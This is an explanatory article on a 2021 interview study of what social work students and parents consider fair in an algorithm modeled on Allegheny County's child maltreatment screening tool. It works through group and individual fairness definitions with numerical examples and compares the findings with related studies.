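# Haiyi Zhu and colleagues' 2021 study of what stakeholders consider fair in child maltreatment prediction

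## The screening tool, the study's question and how the interviews worked

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) asked how people without technical training can tell the designers of a predictive algorithm what they consider fair. They tried out a method in interviews with 12 social work students and parents. Of three statistical rules, the participants most often favored the one requiring the algorithm to make mistakes equally often in every group, but no rule had everyone's support. All 12 gave the same answer on only one of 14 pairs of child welfare cases. Haiyi Zhu, the last of the seven authors, researches human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University and was an associate professor there in October 2024 (Zhu, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2024).

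The interviews used a simplified algorithm based on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate.

### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County has 1.2 million residents and includes the city of Pittsburgh. When a teacher or relative there suspects child mistreatment, they call a hotline, and state staff put the report into one of two legal classes. The county must investigate every report that alleges abuse as state law defines it, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The other class consists mainly of neglect reports but also covers truancy and drug use by parents. It made up about 82 percent of reports after the tool was introduced, according to Allegheny County Department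 of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). The county's call screeners decide whether to screen these reports in, which sends them on for investigation, or screen them out, which closes them without one. The county uses the AFST only for this decision.

Until August 2016 the screeners relied on their own judgment. They could look up a family in the county's Data Warehouse, which linked records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other services, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that screeners were screening in almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screening out one in four of the highest-risk ones. The department presumably measured risk with the model's own scores,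 calculated afterwards, so the figures are better evidence that the screeners' decisions differed from the model's scores than that the screeners were wrong.

Today the screener takes down the allegations, checks the names against the Data Warehouse and runs the AFST. For each child in the household, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses past reports, court and jail records, birth records and other county data about everyone named in the report, but not their race. The screener sees one number from 1 to 20, the highest score of any child in the home.

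The county's public web page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm" within two years. This is looser than the technical accounts, which say the model predicts removal. Removal is a decision by caseworkers and judges, and it can miss harm that nobody discovers. The first version of the model also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

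The county has set a default for the highest scores. If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice in place of the number, and the software selects "screen in." A supervisor can still close the report but must explicitly approve doing so. As of April 2024, the software also selected "screen out" by default if the score was 1 to 12 and no child was under seven. Supervisors have the final say in every case and regularly override the defaults. In an early study that the county cites, they overrode about a quarter of the high-risk ones. Investigators and later caseworkers don't see the score.

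The tool is still in use. At the end of October 2026, the county's web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it in the present tense as an aid to screeners and supervisors, without naming a version. Version 1 dates from August 2016 and Version 2 from December 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). Screeners have had Version 3 since July 2019, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call it the most recent version in their July 2026 article.

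### Why ask anyone what is fair?

Measurement alone can't easily settle whether screening treats families fairly, because the answer depends on which families one thinks should be compared. In the same county, more than half of the reports involve a Black child, while 13.5 percent of residents are Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the AFST, screeners sent reports involving Black children for investigation 11 percentage points more often than reports involving White children. The gap was 6 points among reports with the same risk score, and between 8.8 and 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. After the tool was introduced, the 11-point gap shrank by 3.3 points. Two of the study's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, belonged to the team that built the AFST, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services notes.

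Computer scientists have turned such ideas into dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness and developed methods for making algorithms satisfy them. No algorithm can satisfy all of the definitions at once, so somebody has to choose among them. Cheng and colleagues argue that the choice should involve stakeholders, meaning people who use an algorithm's output at work or may be affected by it. They point to a scheduling tool for Boston schools whose designers wanted to cut the cost of busing, improve racial equity and let students start at hours that suited their age. The designers had not accounted for families with children at different schools or lower-income parents who could not change their working hours, and the plan failed for lack of support.

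Researchers had already run surveys and workshops on what the public thinks about fair algorithms, but Zhu and colleagues found the results difficult to translate into criteria that a system could follow. Critics had faulted earlier methods for recording people's choices without their reasons. Many ways of involving outsiders in algorithm design also assumed more technical knowledge than a parent or a caseworker is likely to have. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked how to draw out ideas of fairness from a community of people who are not technical experts. They call this elicitation, and their version combines an interactive display with a planned interview. The interviews about child maltreatment were mainly a trial of that method and only secondarily a study of opinion.

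Such a conversation requires terms for an algorithm's errors. Suppose that 100 reports come in and 20 of them concern children who are truly at high risk. The base rate, which is the share of a group truly at high risk, is then 20 percent. Suppose the algorithm labels 23 reports high risk and is right about 15 of them. The 5 high-risk children it missed are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 5 out of 20, or 25 percent. The 8 low-risk reports it labeled high risk are false positives, and the false positive rate is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. If the base rate were 40 percent and the two error rates stayed the same, the algorithm would label 36 reports high risk instead of 23. A group with a higher base rate can therefore receive more high-risk labels even when the algorithm's error rates are the same for every group.

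A screening error can leave a child in danger without an investigation (a false negative) or subject a family to an investigation it did not need (a false positive). In real cases, though, nobody can observe who is truly at high risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues count errors by whether the child was later removed from home, which is an imperfect measure of harm.

### The participants and the data

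The researchers recruited social workers by asking the social work departments of four public universities in the United States to email their students. They recruited parents by posting on their own social media accounts and writing to parent groups. Eight social work students and four parents took part. The researchers call the eight students social workers and describe the people they were looking for as having experience of investigating abuse allegations, but their table of participants shows that five of the students had experience as social workers and three had none. The students were all under 35. Three of the four parents were between 45 and 54, and only two of the four still had a child under 18. One of the 12 participants was Black. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system.

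Each participant joined a video call of about 90 minutes, shared their screen so the researcher could follow, and received a $30 gift card.

Because the county's data are so sensitive, the study used only synthetic cases modeled on a dataset from the Department of Human Services. The researchers also reduced the AFST's score to two labels, high risk and low risk. This makes error rates easy to define and pairs of cases easy to judge, but it simplifies the screener's task. In the county, a 9 means something different from a 16, and screeners have no default decision for scores in the middle of the range. The closest thing in practice to the study's "high risk" label is the high-risk protocol.

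The cases also contained much less information than real ones. Call screening draws on more than 100 attributes, and the researchers judged that showing them all would overwhelm people. Participants saw only a selection, including the type of allegation, earlier reports about the family, the number of parents, the wealth of the area, who had made the report and how the alleged perpetrator was related to the child. The cases also gave the family's race, which the AFST does not use, so participants who said whether an algorithm should take race into account were judging a possible design rather than the county's.

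Two authors transcribed the 20.5 hours of audio from the calls. The team analyzed the transcripts using grounded theory, in which researchers tag passages with short codes, revise the codes as they compare passages, and build themes from the material instead of testing a hypothesis set in advance. They followed Kathy Charmaz's variant, which lets analysts draw on existing theory. The method is a sensible choice for 12 participants, because the reasons people gave can support stronger conclusions than the counts can.

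### Three views and four steps

The display offers three views of the algorithm. In the group view, the user picks an attribute, such as the child's age, and a performance measure, such as the false positive rate. A bar chart then compares the groups, with the same information in words underneath. The case-by-case view shows two cases side by side as cards, each with the algorithm's label at the top and the case's features below. The similarity view compares one case with all the others, which appear as dots ordered from most to least similar and colored by the label each received. Users can change how much each feature counts toward similarity, which reorders the dots.

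Throughout the interview participants thought aloud, a technique from usability research in which people say what is going through their minds as they work with a screen. Cheng and colleagues planned four steps:

1. Participants compared pairs of cases on the cards with the algorithm's labels hidden. They said whether the two should receive the same label and, if not, which case should have priority. The 14 pairs were the same for everyone and began with cases that differed in a single feature.
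2. They compared further pairs, now drawn at random and with the labels showing. They pointed out any treatment that they thought unfair and said whether the algorithm seemed biased in general.
3. In the similarity view they ranked the features by importance, picked out cases that deserved priority, and looked for similar cases with different labels.
4. In the group view they chose the groups that worried them most and examined how the algorithm performed on each. If they thought that it treated a group unfairly, the interviewer asked why.

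The researchers hid the labels in step one so that participants would state their own views before they knew the algorithm's. By the same logic, questions about rules for whole groups would have come in step four, next to the charts, but the researchers moved them to step one to save time. They asked whether a fair algorithm should ignore a given attribute, give high-risk labels at the same rate in each group, or make both kinds of error at the same rate in each group. They asked this about five sensitive attributes, which are features across which people fear unfair treatment: the child's age, the child's gender, the family's race, the family's use of public assistance and the perpetrator's gender.

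Participants therefore answered with the help of explanatory diagrams, similar to ones in the published paper that show infants and adolescents sorted into boxes. They had not yet seen how the algorithm performed for any real grouping of the cases, so they were giving opinions on principles. Whether the charts would have changed anyone's mind is unknown. The paired cases were still fresh in their memory, though, and at least one student reasoned directly from them. When asked whether a fair algorithm should label children of different ages high risk at the same rate, she said no, because she had chosen the younger children in the pairs.

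## Three definitions of group fairness and what participants said about them

Group fairness is about how an algorithm treats whole categories of people, such as infants and adolescents. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about three definitions of it: unawareness, statistical parity and equalized odds.

### What the definitions require

Unawareness requires that the algorithm not use the sensitive attribute. The standard objection is that other information can stand in for it. A zip code may predict a family's race so well that deleting race from the data changes little. The AFST leaves out race, but if the jail records and other data it uses differ by race, its scores may also differ by race.

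Statistical parity requires the same rate of high-risk labels in every group. For infants and adolescents, this can be written as

P(high-risk label | infant) = P(high-risk label | adolescent),

where the bar means "given that the child is." True risk does not appear in the formula, and most objections start from there. An algorithm could choose carefully among infants and at random among adolescents and still satisfy the rule. If one group has a higher base rate, the algorithm can equalize the labels only by making more mistakes in at least one group.

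Equalized odds does take true risk into account. It requires two equalities:

P(high-risk label | truly low risk, infant) = P(high-risk label | truly low risk, adolescent)

P(low-risk label | truly high risk, infant) = P(low-risk label | truly high risk, adolescent)

The first line equalizes false positive rates and the second equalizes false negative rates. The usual objection to equalized odds is that it conflicts with other reasonable criteria when base rates differ.

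Suppose the county receives reports about 100 infants, 40 of them truly at high risk, and 100 adolescents, 20 of them truly at high risk. In both groups, the algorithm labels 80 percent of the high-risk children and 10 percent of the low-risk children as high risk.

| | Infants | Adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Truly high risk | 40 | 20 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 32 | 16 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 6 | 8 |
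| All high-risk labels | 38 | 24 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 84% | 67% |

Equalized odds holds here, but statistical parity fails, because the algorithm labels 38 infants and only 24 adolescents high-risk. Labeling 38 adolescents would restore parity, but only 20 adolescents are truly at high risk, so at least 18 of the 80 low-risk ones would be labeled high-risk, a false positive rate of at least 22.5 percent. Labeling only 24 infants would also restore parity, but the algorithm would then miss at least 16 of the 40 high-risk infants.

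When equalized odds holds, the gap between the groups' labeling rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the share of high-risk children caught and the false positive rate. In the example, that is 0.20 × 0.70, or 14 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the algorithm labels high-risk children no more often than low-risk ones, which would make it useless. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, also find that both rules can hold together only with equal base rates or a random classifier. They add that anyone can check statistical parity by counting labels, while checking equalized odds requires reliable information about who was truly at risk.

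The last row of the table shows that a high-risk label is more likely to be correct for an infant than for an adolescent. The algorithm could make the label equally reliable for both groups, while still identifying 16 high-risk adolescents, by wrongly labeling three low-risk adolescents as high-risk instead of eight. But the false positive rate for adolescents would then fall to 3.75 percent, compared with 10 percent for infants, and equalized odds would no longer hold.

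### How the 12 participants answered

Each participant answered yes or no on each definition for each of the five sensitive attributes, for a total of 60 answers per definition. The share in favor was 66.7 percent for equalized odds, 43.3 percent for statistical parity and 41.7 percent for unawareness.

The 66.7 percent support for equalized odds came from eight people who said yes for all five attributes. Two students and two parents said no every time. Six people supported unawareness for the child's gender, six for the family's race, six for the perpetrator's gender, five for public assistance and two for the child's age. Seven people supported statistical parity for the child's gender, six for the family's race and three for the child's age, and it received ten yes answers in total for public assistance and the perpetrator's gender.

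The researchers did not ask anyone to rank the definitions, and participants could endorse more than one. Parity led unawareness by only one answer, 26 to 25. For the child's gender, eight of the 12 participants endorsed equalized odds and seven endorsed parity, so at least three endorsed both. Yet a useful algorithm can satisfy both only if boys and girls in the reports are equally likely to be at high risk. The percentages therefore show how many people found each rule acceptable, and only roughly, because participants understood the questions differently.

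### Whether the algorithm should know

The paper refers to the students as S1 to S8 and the parents as P1 to P4. Most participants wanted the algorithm to use the child's age because they thought age affected risk. S2 said that a child who cannot yet speak is "definitely" at higher risk than one who can. S7 disagreed and wanted the algorithm to focus on the type of alleged abuse. She did not object to using personal characteristics in general, though, and thought an algorithm should consider "any factor that's supported by research" as a predictor of outcomes.

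Participants who shared a concern about discrimination disagreed about whether the algorithm should use race. P3 didn't want it to, because using race "opens up... room for systemic racism." She made an exception for reporting disparities, which is sensible because nobody can check whether the algorithm treats racial groups differently without a record of race. S1 wanted the algorithm to have a family's race so that it could "negate any... racial biases." S4 went further and said that people of color "should be prioritized over white people" because they are disproportionately affected and need the help. However, S4 favored unawareness for gender, to keep people's biases out of the algorithm.

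A much larger study also found that people were divided over giving some groups priority. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, surveyed 1,193 people about algorithms for hiring and bail. In hiring, liberals rated an algorithm that prioritized historically marginalized groups as favorably as one that treated everyone equally, while conservatives rated it as negatively as one that favored privileged groups. For bail decisions, members of racial minorities viewed prioritizing marginalized groups favorably, but members of the dominant racial group did not.

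Priority in those cases means a job interview or release from jail, which the person presumably wants. In child welfare it means an investigation, which S4 treated as help for a child but a family may experience as a threat. Two people who agree that an algorithm should correct for racism can therefore disagree about whether it should give Black families more or fewer high-risk labels.

### Equal rates of high-risk labels

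Several participants liked statistical parity as a goal but not as a test of fairness. Participant S5 wanted "similar numbers" across groups but would accept a difference "as long as you're still detecting fairly." The paper reports many more reasons against parity than for it, so people's reasons for supporting it are less clear.

The most common objection, as in the worked example, was that some groups could be expected to have more high-risk cases than others. P4 expected more high-risk labels among younger children and did not think the age groups "should be looked at the same." S7 accepted parity between girls and boys "with an asterisk," because she expected more high-risk cases among girls when the allegation was sexual abuse. Others objected to making parity a target. S8 worried that the algorithm would be "focused on meeting a number," and P2 said that balancing the rates so that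 the algorithm looks fair means "you're manipulating the situation."

S3 proposed her own criterion, that high-risk labels should match what demographic data show about who suffers abuse. She also applied it to perpetrators, saying the data show they are more likely to be men. But the data include only abuse that somebody reported and the authorities confirmed. S8 pointed out that more adults see school-age children than see younger ones, so older children may have more referrals without suffering more abuse. If people report one group more readily, S3's criterion would send more of that group's families for investigation, and the investigations could add to the records used to justify the criterion. S3 knew that some groups might be under-reported or over-represented but still wanted the labels to match the data as closely as possible. Cheng and colleagues warn that this could reinforce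 historical injustice.

A common sign of bias in child welfare is the over-representation of Black children among those whom agencies investigate or place in foster care. The researchers describe this as a failure of statistical parity. Because participants split six to six on whether a fair algorithm must satisfy parity across races, the researchers infer that common measures of bias in past decisions may not be reliable criteria for designing an algorithm.

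The split only weakly supports that inference. Half of the participants endorsed parity for race, and only the child's gender drew more support. We also can't tell from twelve volunteers which way a larger group would lean. Those who said no may still see a disparity as a reason to look for bias. P1, for example, wouldn't call an algorithm unfair just because it "predicts differently across different races," but that doesn't mean he would ignore the difference.

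The two measures also cover different groups. Over-representation usually compares the children in the system with the whole population, while the interview question concerned only cases that had already reached the algorithm. If the algorithm labeled the same share of reports high-risk in every racial group, it would satisfy parity, but Black children would be as over-represented among those with the label as they already are among Allegheny County's reports. Participants' views on parity in the algorithm therefore don't establish whether they think over-representation indicates bias. Their answers do support the more modest claim that people who care about racial fairness disagree about whether to require equal rates.

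### Equal errors and their price

Many participants already wanted an algorithm that was as accurate as possible and equally accurate for everyone, and equalized odds came closest to this. S6 wanted "the same accuracy" and wanted it "to be really high across all groups." The researchers had asked about equal accuracy, but equalized odds does not require the algorithm to be right equally often for each group, which is what accuracy usually means. In the worked example, equalized odds holds exactly, yet the algorithm labels 86 percent of infants and 88 percent of adolescents correctly. Some of those who said yes may have had overall accuracy in mind.

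Fairness is harder to judge when an algorithm works better for one group. Suppose it identifies 80 percent of high-risk infants but only 70 percent of high-risk adolescents. If nobody can improve it for adolescents, the designers can equalize the rates by making it worse for infants. Out of 40 high-risk infants, it would miss four more, and no adolescent would be safer. Participants generally rejected this approach. S8 called lowering a group's accuracy "counter-intuitive" and opposed equalized odds for that reason. S5 also opposed lowering accuracy but endorsed equalized odds for every attribute. P3 accepted lower accuracy for one group to achieve equality.

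Two participants who liked equal accuracy also described cases in which they would want it to be unequal. If equal accuracy wasn't possible, S6 preferred higher accuracy for larger groups, because that would help the most children, and for the groups suffering the most abuse. These two preferences would conflict if a small group suffered the most abuse. S4 wanted the algorithm to be more accurate for people of color, whom they considered more at risk.

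Another reason S8 opposed requiring equal errors was that she wanted to know where the algorithm was less accurate, so that people could find out why and improve it. P1 thought staff could take known differences in accuracy into account, because they do not have to follow the algorithm. Designers can still publish error rates under equalized odds, but if they meet it by worsening predictions for the group with better results, they may hide a problem that S8 would want to fix.

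Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, found that people with some technical training also disliked this kind of leveling. Their 85 respondents rated versions of a hospital's cancer-detection system after seeing how accurate a model was when trained separately on each of two racial groups. In one example, these initial accuracies were 88 and 78 percent, and the final system could have 88 percent accuracy for both groups, 83 percent for both, or the original gap. When the initial accuracies were equal or missing, respondents preferred equal accuracy. When they differed, respondents rated keeping the gap as fairer than giving both groups the midpoint.

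On average they even rated the gap above raising the weaker group to the level of the stronger one, though the evidence for this preference was weaker. This is surprising because raising the weaker group harms nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judged each option against the starting figures. People who opposed leveling down in the 2021 interviews had a simpler reason. They did not want the algorithm to miss children it could have found.

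### Would other people choose the same rules?

Participants in the 2021 study rarely changed their answers from one attribute to another. On average they gave the same answer for 4.4 of the five attributes, or 87.8 percent. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence of consistent beliefs, and S8 said she felt "similarly regardless of the identity." But at least three of five yes-or-no answers always match, so the lowest possible score is 60 percent, and random answers would average about 69 percent. The perfect consistency on equalized odds also raises the average, which is about 82 percent for the other two definitions.

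Earlier research had suggested that people favor a different definition, statistical parity. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited 100 online workers to judge algorithms that predicted crime and another 100 to judge algorithms that predicted skin cancer. Each worker saw up to 20 pairs of algorithms, with the predictions and true outcomes for ten imaginary people, and chose the more discriminatory algorithm in each pair. The researchers worked out which of four fairness definitions best fitted each worker's choices. Statistical parity was the best fit for 80 percent of the workers in the crime scenario and 73 percent in the cancer scenario.

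Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the setting and from interviewing relevant stakeholders instead of the general public. The choice of definitions probably matters too, since the four candidates in 2019 included equal false negative rates, which is one component of equalized odds, but not equalized odds itself. The online workers also judged particular sets of predictions, in which unequal numbers of labels are easy to spot, while the 2021 participants considered general rules. Srivastava and colleagues tried to make the other definitions easier to use by showing the relevant figures to 20 people in each scenario. Parity still fitted the answers of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only nine of the 20 in the cancer scenario.

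The two studies' findings are more similar on accuracy. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose among a system that was 94 percent accurate overall but worse for women, one that was 86 percent accurate for both sexes, and a compromise. People gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were high, such as when a mistake could shorten a patient's life.

A recent study of credit ratings found almost the opposite on parity. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to choose the features that mattered for fairness and, for each one, to pick one of eight standard measures or devise their own. Nobody chose statistical parity, but 18 of the 128 choices were for a version that compares groups only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as savings. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular measure,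 with 31 choices. It requires a person's prediction to stay the same if one feature, such as gender, changes and everything else does not. Equalized odds received ten choices.

In the credit study, 20 of the 26 participants used different measures for different features. This doesn't necessarily contradict the consistency in the 2021 study, because the participants had a different task. Someone can accept equalized odds for both age and race and still prefer other measures for each when given a longer list. The credit study also covered more varied features, including whether the applicant had given a telephone number. It shows little about how popular unawareness is, because the researchers set aside answers that called for leaving features out of the model.

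Luo, Ghanta and colleagues gave people more freedom in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (February 2026). Their 18 participants built 47 criteria of their own for a credit-rating system. Nine participants wrote rules that kept certain features out of the model's training, which is close to unawareness but extends to items such as telephone numbers. Two participants combined statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, requiring that men and women receive good ratings at the same rate and that no individual's rating depend on gender.

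## Comparing individual cases

Equalized odds concerns averages across groups, so an algorithm can satisfy it for infants and adolescents and still label one infant high-risk while missing another in almost the same situation. Individual fairness addresses this by requiring the algorithm to treat similar cases similarly.

### Who decides which cases are similar?

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this idea into a formula. They assumed that every pair of people has a distance between 0 and 1, and that a small distance means the two are alike for the task at hand. An algorithm M that assigns each person a probability of each outcome is then fair if, for every pair x and y,

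D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d is the distance between the people and D is the distance between their probabilities. With only two labels, D can be the difference between their chances of a high-risk label. If two reports are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of that label, the other must have a chance between 60 and 80 percent.

The definition works poorly with the definite labels that the 2021 participants saw. With these labels, D is either 0 or 1, so any two reports less than 1 apart must have the same label, and a chain of small differences could require everyone to have the same label. The definition works better with the probabilities that the AFST estimates. But giving everyone the same probability always satisfies the formula, so designers have to look for the most useful algorithm among those that satisfy it.

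Dwork and colleagues called justifying the distances "one of the most challenging aspects" of their approach. They suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply the distances, or that the users of a service could help define them. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe the difficulty of learning the distances as a barrier to using individual fairness. In their credit-rating study, Luo and colleagues note that AI experts usually check group fairness instead.

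Comparing cases is difficult partly because people disagree on moral grounds about whether, for example, a 4-year-old and a 12-year-old with the same allegation count as similar. Cheng and colleagues tried to get around this by letting participants set their own measure of similarity and by asking them to judge pairs of cases.

### Setting the weights

In the similarity view, participants could give each feature a weight. The display then calculated how far each case p was from another case q:

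d(p, q) = √[w₁(q₁ − p₁)² + w₂(q₂ − p₂)² + … + wₙ(qₙ − pₙ)²]

Here p₁ and q₁ are the two cases' values for the first feature, and w₁ is the weight the participant gave it. Suppose there are only two features, the child's age and the number of prior referrals, both scaled from 0 to 1.

| | Age | Prior referrals | Distance if both weights are 1 | Distance if age has weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 0.2 | 0 | | |
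| Case Q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Case R | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With equal weights, Q is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 from the reference case and R is 0.4 away, so R is more similar. A participant who thinks age is irrelevant would set its weight to 0, which would make Q more similar. If the algorithm labeled the reference case high-risk and Q low-risk, this participant would have more reason to object than someone who gave age full weight.

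However, because a distance has no direction, it can show that Q differs from the reference case but not which child should have priority. The formula also adds up the features separately, so it cannot make a child's age matter more for one type of allegation than for another.

Olson and colleagues use a more flexible formula, the Mahalanobis distance, in which differences in two features can reinforce or offset each other. The 2021 formula is the special case without these interactions. Olson and colleagues' algorithm infers the distance from answers to questions such as "is the first case more similar to the second or the third?", so nobody has to set weights, and it allows for mistaken answers. But it assumes that all the answers reflect a single true distance, while the 2021 participants may each have had a different one in mind.

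### The 14 pairs

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum argue that even experts can hardly judge how similar two people are, but can much more easily say who deserves the same treatment. In the 2021 interviews, the researchers asked participants for this easier kind of judgment on the 14 fixed pairs of cases. Participants could say that both cases should get the same label, that only case A should be labeled high-risk, or that only case B should be. They could also say they had no opinion or weren't comfortable answering.

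Cheng and colleagues describe the answers to eight pairs in some detail:

| Pair | What differed | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Child's age | 6 for the younger child, 5 for the same label |
| 2 | Child's gender | At least 10 for the same label |
| 3 | Family's race | At least 10 for the same label |
| 5 | Perpetrator's gender | At least 10 for the same label |
| 6 | Type of allegation, perpetrator's age | All 12 for the more serious allegation |
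| 7 | Prior referrals, family's race | 11 for the family with more referrals |
| 11 | Number of parents, wealth of the area, perpetrator's relationship to the child | 6 for the child with a single parent, a poorer area and a perpetrator who was not a parent; 5 for the same label |
| 14 | Number of parents, child's age and gender | 5 for a younger boy with two parents, 3 for an older girl with one parent, 4 for the same label |

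On each of the other six pairs, between seven and nine people gave the same answer. The researchers emphasize that only pair 6 was unanimous and take this as a sign that most pairs have no single best answer. But unanimity is a demanding test, and at least nine of the 12 people agreed on eight of the 14 pairs. The answers to pair 14 are spread about as evenly as random choices would be, but the answers to most other pairs are far more lopsided.

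Only six participants wanted an algorithm to ignore the family's race, yet at least 10 wanted the same label for two cases that differed only in race. So at least four must have accepted an algorithm having access to a family's race but opposed different labels because of race alone. These views are compatible if the algorithm uses race to interpret other information, for example by giving less weight to police records in heavily policed communities.

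The findings on age are harder to interpret. The paper says that participants "universally agreed" that the child's age, the type of allegation and prior referrals were more important than other features. But five participants wanted the same label for two cases that differed only in age. S5 said of age, "I don't really think [it] should make a difference," although she called it "an important factor" when discussing groups.

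The answer options may explain some of this. A participant who gave one case priority was also saying that the other should be low-risk. Someone who thought both children needed an investigation, but the younger one more urgently, had to choose the same answer. The results are therefore consistent with wide agreement that age matters, but they don't show that participants agreed age alone should decide who gets an investigation.

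### How people compared the cases

Some participants built a story from the few facts on the cards and imagined what might have happened where information was missing. S1 wanted to know whether a report involved something like an inattentive babysitter or, much more worrying to her, physical or sexual abuse. These participants weighed the possible stories and chose the child who seemed in more immediate danger.

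Others went through the features looking for differences. S6 noticed that two cases differed only in income and a prior referral, and chose the one with the referral. When several differences seemed equally important, some people counted them. S4 thought race was a reason to prioritize case B, while public assistance and socioeconomic factors were reasons to prioritize case A, and so chose A "because it's two to one." Counting is quick, but it can include poverty twice, since a family's use of public assistance and the wealth of its area both partly reflect it.

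A feature can also indicate either higher or lower risk. S8 observed that public assistance might protect a child or show that the family was struggling, depending on why the family needed it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that extra information like this could help both the model and the screener.

More information would make the comparisons harder, though. P1 found it "tricky to compare things this way" when several features differed and thought that changing one at a time would be easier. The fixed pairs differed in at most three features, but the random pairs that followed could differ in many more. The researchers did not measure mental effort, so their only evidence of overload is participants' comments. The comments suggest that people find it easiest to judge nearly identical cases, but real reports have over 100 attributes and will rarely match that closely.

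Some participants also called a prediction unfair without comparing it with anything. S6 objected to a low-risk label for a child whose only parent had allegedly abused drugs or alcohol. When the interviewer asked whether she was comparing the case with a similar one, she answered, "I just think it's unfair." Individual fairness doesn't cover her complaint that the label was wrong, because an algorithm that wrongly gave every such child a low-risk label would treat them all alike.

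*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. He reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else. A developer would need to separate the two kinds of complaint, because S6's objection calls for correcting one prediction and doesn't imply anything about how the algorithm should treat two cases relative to each other.

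### Training a model on the answers

Cheng and colleagues did not retrain a model, but they explain how a developer could start by turning each answer into a constraint on the model. If a participant gives case A priority over case B, the model should give A a higher risk score than B. Because the cards showed only some of each case's features, the constraint could apply either to the average score of all cases that share the features shown for A or only to typical ones.

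Jung and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2021 study, had already built a training method of this kind. It looks for the most accurate model that keeps violations of people's constraints below a chosen limit. Suppose eight of 12 people give A priority over B, but the model gives A a 40 percent chance of a high-risk label and B a 60 percent chance. If the developer tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points, this 20-point gap is 15 points too large. The method multiplies the excess by the share of people who hold the view, two-thirds, to get 10 points. It then averages these figures over all the pairs and compares the result with the limit.

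They tested the method with 43 undergraduates and COMPAS data, which are records of Florida defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. Each student saw 50 pairs of defendants and said which pairs the model should treat equally. The accuracy lost by following these judgments varied widely. For some students, a small loss removed most of the violations, while for others, reducing violations lowered accuracy about as much as replacing some of the model's predictions with random ones. Students who chose more pairs tended to end up with less accurate models, but even among those who chose about 16, the models' error rates differed by up to nearly 8 percentage points. The students had no personal stake in COMPAS, and the researchers measured the results on the same data they used for training.

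*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) proposes a method in which people give feedback while the algorithm is running. In each round, the algorithm makes predictions about a small group, and an auditor points out one pair that it treated too differently, if there is one. The auditor never has to say how similar the two people are. The algorithm then adjusts, and the researchers prove that the number of rounds with a violation grows roughly with the square root of the total number of rounds. Under this bound, a hundred times as many rounds would bring only about ten times as many violations.

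This resembles the second step of the 2021 interviews, when participants looked for unfair treatment with the labels showing. But the proof assumes that the auditor finds a violation whenever one exists, and the interviews give reason to doubt that people could do this with complicated cases. The algorithm also receives the true outcomes after each round, while the AFST's developers would have to wait much longer because it predicts removals over two years.

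### When the answers conflict

People's answers can also conflict. For pair 1, six people wanted a higher label for the younger child and five wanted the same label for both, and no model can do both. Jung and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a weaker constraint, which requires the child with priority to score at least as high as the other. These eleven answers then support scoring the younger child at least as high as the older one, and five of them also support the reverse. Equal scores satisfy all of these constraints, but the six people who wanted priority for the younger child get it only if optimizing for accuracy happens to give that child a higher score.

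Following the majority on each pair doesn't always work either. Suppose that three people rank cases A, B and C from most to least urgent:

| | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A model that followed these majorities would have to score A higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. The model could satisfy the weaker constraint only by giving all three the same score. Each person's ranking is consistent, so the contradiction comes only from combining them.

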